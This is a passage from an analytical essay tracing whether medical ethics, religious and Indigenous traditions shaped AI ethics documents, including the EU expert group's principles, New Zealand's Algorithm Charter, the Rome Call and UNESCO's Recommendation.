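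The AI experts did not need to decide either, because dignity was part of European law by 2018. They cited McCrudden's *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* (2008) for the idea that every person has an "intrinsic worth". McCrudden thinks people agree on a minimum core of this kind but on little else, so judges in different countries use dignity to reach different results.

Dignity may still have influenced the EU AI Act's ban on certain kinds of social scoring. Legislators gave the right to dignity as one reason for the ban, but they also cited discrimination and the exclusion of groups, which might have been enough to justify it. In the 2018 draft, the experts had placed their objection to government scoring under citizens' rights rather than dignity.

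### From medical ethics to AI ethics

The same draft also shows the influence of American medical ethics, which is even better documented. In 1979 the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which gives doctors and researchers four principles: respect patients' autonomy, do no harm (non-maleficence), do good (beneficence) and be just. Americans were then reacting to scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Congress set up a national commission in response, and Beauchamp worked for it.

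The four principles of medical ethics reached EU policymakers through AI4People, a European project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In 2018 its members examined nine principles from the European Commission's ethics advisers and 36 from other groups, and sorted them all under those four. They added a fifth, explicability, because people need to understand how an AI system reaches its results and who is responsible for them.

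The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence adopted all five principles in its draft, credited AI4People and traced the first four to Beauchamp and Childress in a footnote. Four people who wrote the AI4People report, including Floridi, were also members of the group. The citations, matching principles and shared authors are better evidence than any of the claims about Confucianism or Shinto has.

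The link is harder to see in the final version. The experts dropped beneficence, turned non-maleficence into "prevention of harm" and justice into "fairness", and kept autonomy and explicability. They also weakened the rule that most resembled medical practice. In the draft, people had a right to opt out of AI decisions and a right of withdrawal, much like volunteers in a drug trial. Under the final version, people should have the option of dealing with a human instead, but only where fundamental rights require it.

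Medical ethics is a professional tradition, and Beauchamp and Childress designed their principles for people who disagree about religion and moral theory. Some Europeans nevertheless found the emphasis on autonomy too American. In the 1998 Barcelona Declaration, European scholars proposed autonomy, dignity, integrity and vulnerability as an alternative. The AI experts had this European list available but organised their principles around the American one. This suggests that the drafters' professional contacts mattered more than where they came from.

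Medical ethics may also have influenced how researchers count principles. Effy Vayena, a bioethicist, co-wrote the AI4People report and, with Jobin and Ienca, the 2019 review, which counts safety and security as "non-maleficence". A company's promise of secure software would therefore count towards a medical principle even if the company had never heard of medical ethics.

### A treaty in New Zealand, a constitution in Thailand

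Some governments name a tradition outright. The New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) commits the agencies that sign it to bring a perspective from *te ao Māori* (the Māori world, or a Māori way of understanding it) into how they build and use algorithms, in keeping with the Treaty of Waitangi. The British Crown and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty in 1840, and New Zealand's courts and governments have drawn duties of partnership from it. The charter's other five commitments cover transparency, consultation, data quality, human rights and human oversight.

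Part of the drafting record survives. In February 2020 Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data network, objected to a draft of the charter. In its *Submission on the Algorithm charter* (2020), the network complained that it was unclear what embedding a Māori perspective meant, how anyone would monitor it, and why the draft did not refer directly to the Treaty. The text published that July names the Treaty. Others may have asked for the same change, but we would expect this sequence if the submission had an effect.

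The network did not get everything it wanted. The government left Māori data sovereignty, the claim that Māori should control data about themselves, for "separate consideration" and never explained what a Māori perspective would require of an algorithm. The New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021), carried out by consultants, found that many of the 27 agencies that had signed the charter did not know how to apply its commitment to a Māori perspective. There were also too few experts to advise them all.

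The consultants report that, at least partly because of the charter, some agencies appointed specialists in Māori data and some consulted individual *iwi* (tribes) about algorithms. But the charter is voluntary, and many agencies already had Māori advisory groups. The commitment mainly affected who took part in decisions, not what the decisions had to be.

Māori ideas are more developed in *Ngā Tikanga Paihere*, the national statistics agency's related guide to using data. The agency built it around ten Māori concepts, including *tapu* (restricted) and *noa* (ordinary), which officials use to consider how sensitive some data are and how accessible they should be. Another concept is *mauri*, the quality of being alive, which Ziesche lists among the non-Western ideas that scholars want to bring into AI ethics.

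Australia shares New Zealand's British heritage and also has Indigenous peoples with very old traditions, but its government never signed a treaty with them. Its eight AI ethics principles have headings such as fairness, contestability and accountability, and none mentions Indigenous people. The comparison with New Zealand isn't perfect, because the Australian principles are mainly for companies and the New Zealand charter is for government agencies. Still, it suggests that a tradition is more likely to appear in a document if the people who hold it have a recognised claim on the government.

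A constitutional clause about a religion may not be enough to bring that religion into a country's AI guidance. Thailand's 2017 constitution directs the state to promote the teachings of Theravada Buddhism, but none of the six headings in the country's AI ethics guideline uses a Buddhist term. The headings cover competitiveness and sustainable development, law and international standards, transparency and accountability, security and privacy, fairness, and reliability.

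Hongladarom compares the Thai guideline with leading foreign ones and places it in the history of Thailand's political struggles. He thinks the drafters' presentation reflects a wish both to preserve traditional values and to modernise. He may be right about its tone, but it is hard to identify anything that brought Buddhism into the text. The constitutional clause is about religious education and protecting the faith. Unlike the Treaty of Waitangi, it gives nobody an obvious reason to demand a say when officials write AI policy.

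### The Rome Call

One would expect a tradition to be most visible when a religious body writes the document. The Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the pope on bioethics, coordinated the working group that drafted the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020). The Academy signed it that February with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government ministry, according to Rome Call's *The call*.

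The drafters did not cite scripture or church teaching. They took the idea of dignity from the Universal Declaration and repeated its statement that people have "reason and conscience". The Vatican-backed text therefore includes "conscience", the word that Chang's colleagues added when he asked for *ren*. Its six principles are also very similar to a list that Microsoft published in 2018.

| Rome Call, 2020 | Microsoft, 2018 |
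|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Inclusion | Inclusiveness |
| Responsibility | Accountability |
| Impartiality | Fairness |
| Reliability | Reliability and safety |
| Security and privacy | Privacy and security |

The document's principles match Microsoft's in number and content, and Microsoft was one of the first signatories, which makes borrowing more likely. The match could still be a coincidence, because Microsoft's principles were common ones.

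Catholic ideas are easier to find in the explanations before the list. The drafters called the earth "our common and shared home", much as Pope Francis had in his 2015 encyclical on the environment. They repeatedly mentioned the weak and the vulnerable, and they wanted schools to teach people to work for the community even when they gain nothing from it. They also asked that elderly people be able to use services offline as other services become digital. This request is unusually concrete for an AI ethics document. It fits Catholic concern for people left behind by progress, though a charity for the elderly might have asked for the same thing.

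The Academy had a reason to keep doctrine out of the Call. Its president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, hoped that companies, governments and other groups would join, and few of them could have signed a statement of Catholic belief. At the launch, he described the Call as "not an official text of the Academy" but a set of shared commitments that it was proposing (Holy See Press Office, *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly*, 2020).

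Vatican officials draw more directly on Catholicism when they write for their own institutions. *Antiqua et nova*, a 2025 note on AI, cites Genesis and Thomas Aquinas. Guidelines that took effect in Vatican City the same month forbid uses of AI that conflict with the pope's mission or the integrity of the Catholic Church, a rule that would make no sense without the religion. The Rome Call has no comparable rule, and signatories face no penalty for ignoring the document.

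In July 2024 leaders of Asian religions signed the Call in Hiroshima. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) counts eleven religions and sixteen new signatories. AFP's *Eastern religions join call for ethical AI* (2024) mentions Buddhist, Sikh and Shinto groups. Pope Francis sent a message about how the "cultural riches of peoples and religions" could contribute to regulating AI. But the new signatories joined the existing Call, and the organisers put their additional requests in a separate Hiroshima Appeal, which mostly concerned peace.

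The signatures are good evidence that leaders of very different religions can accept the same principles, but not evidence that their religions shaped those principles, since the text was already four years old when they signed it. Shinto groups, for example, have now signed an AI ethics document, but the document came from Rome. The Holy See Press Office describes the Call as representative of most people on the planet because 85% of people identify with a religious tradition, but a leader's signature is very little evidence of what ordinary believers think of AI.

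### Interconnectedness at UNESCO

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, asked 24 experts to draft its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in November 2021. One of the Recommendation's four groups of values is "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Under this heading, it says that every human "belongs to a greater whole", which thrives when all its parts can thrive. It also describes all living creatures as interconnected with each other and with nature.

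The wording resembles the African philosophy of Ubuntu. Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop, wrote that a person with Ubuntu knows that he or she "belongs in a greater whole". The chair of UNESCO's expert group, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, is a South African philosopher, so Ubuntu could plausibly have influenced the text. But the Recommendation does not name Ubuntu, and a similar phrase and the chair's nationality are much weaker evidence than the footnote to Beauchamp and Childress. Buddhists and ecologists also teach that living things depend on each other. Settling the matter would require minutes or an interview that identified who proposed the sentence and why.

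The heading in the experts' 2020 draft was "living in harmony and peace". The revision removed harmony from the heading and moved interconnectedness into it. Readers could have attributed the value to Confucianism in the draft and to Ubuntu in the final text, although much of the explanation below the heading stayed the same.

It is also difficult to find a rule that depends on the value. UNESCO turns the Recommendation into policy mainly through a questionnaire that helps governments assess how ready they are for AI. More than 70 countries have taken part, according to The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025). One question is whether a government has considered the effects of AI on land and water use. The Recommendation's separate value on protecting the environment is enough to explain this question, though the question would also fit a belief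 that people and nature are connected.
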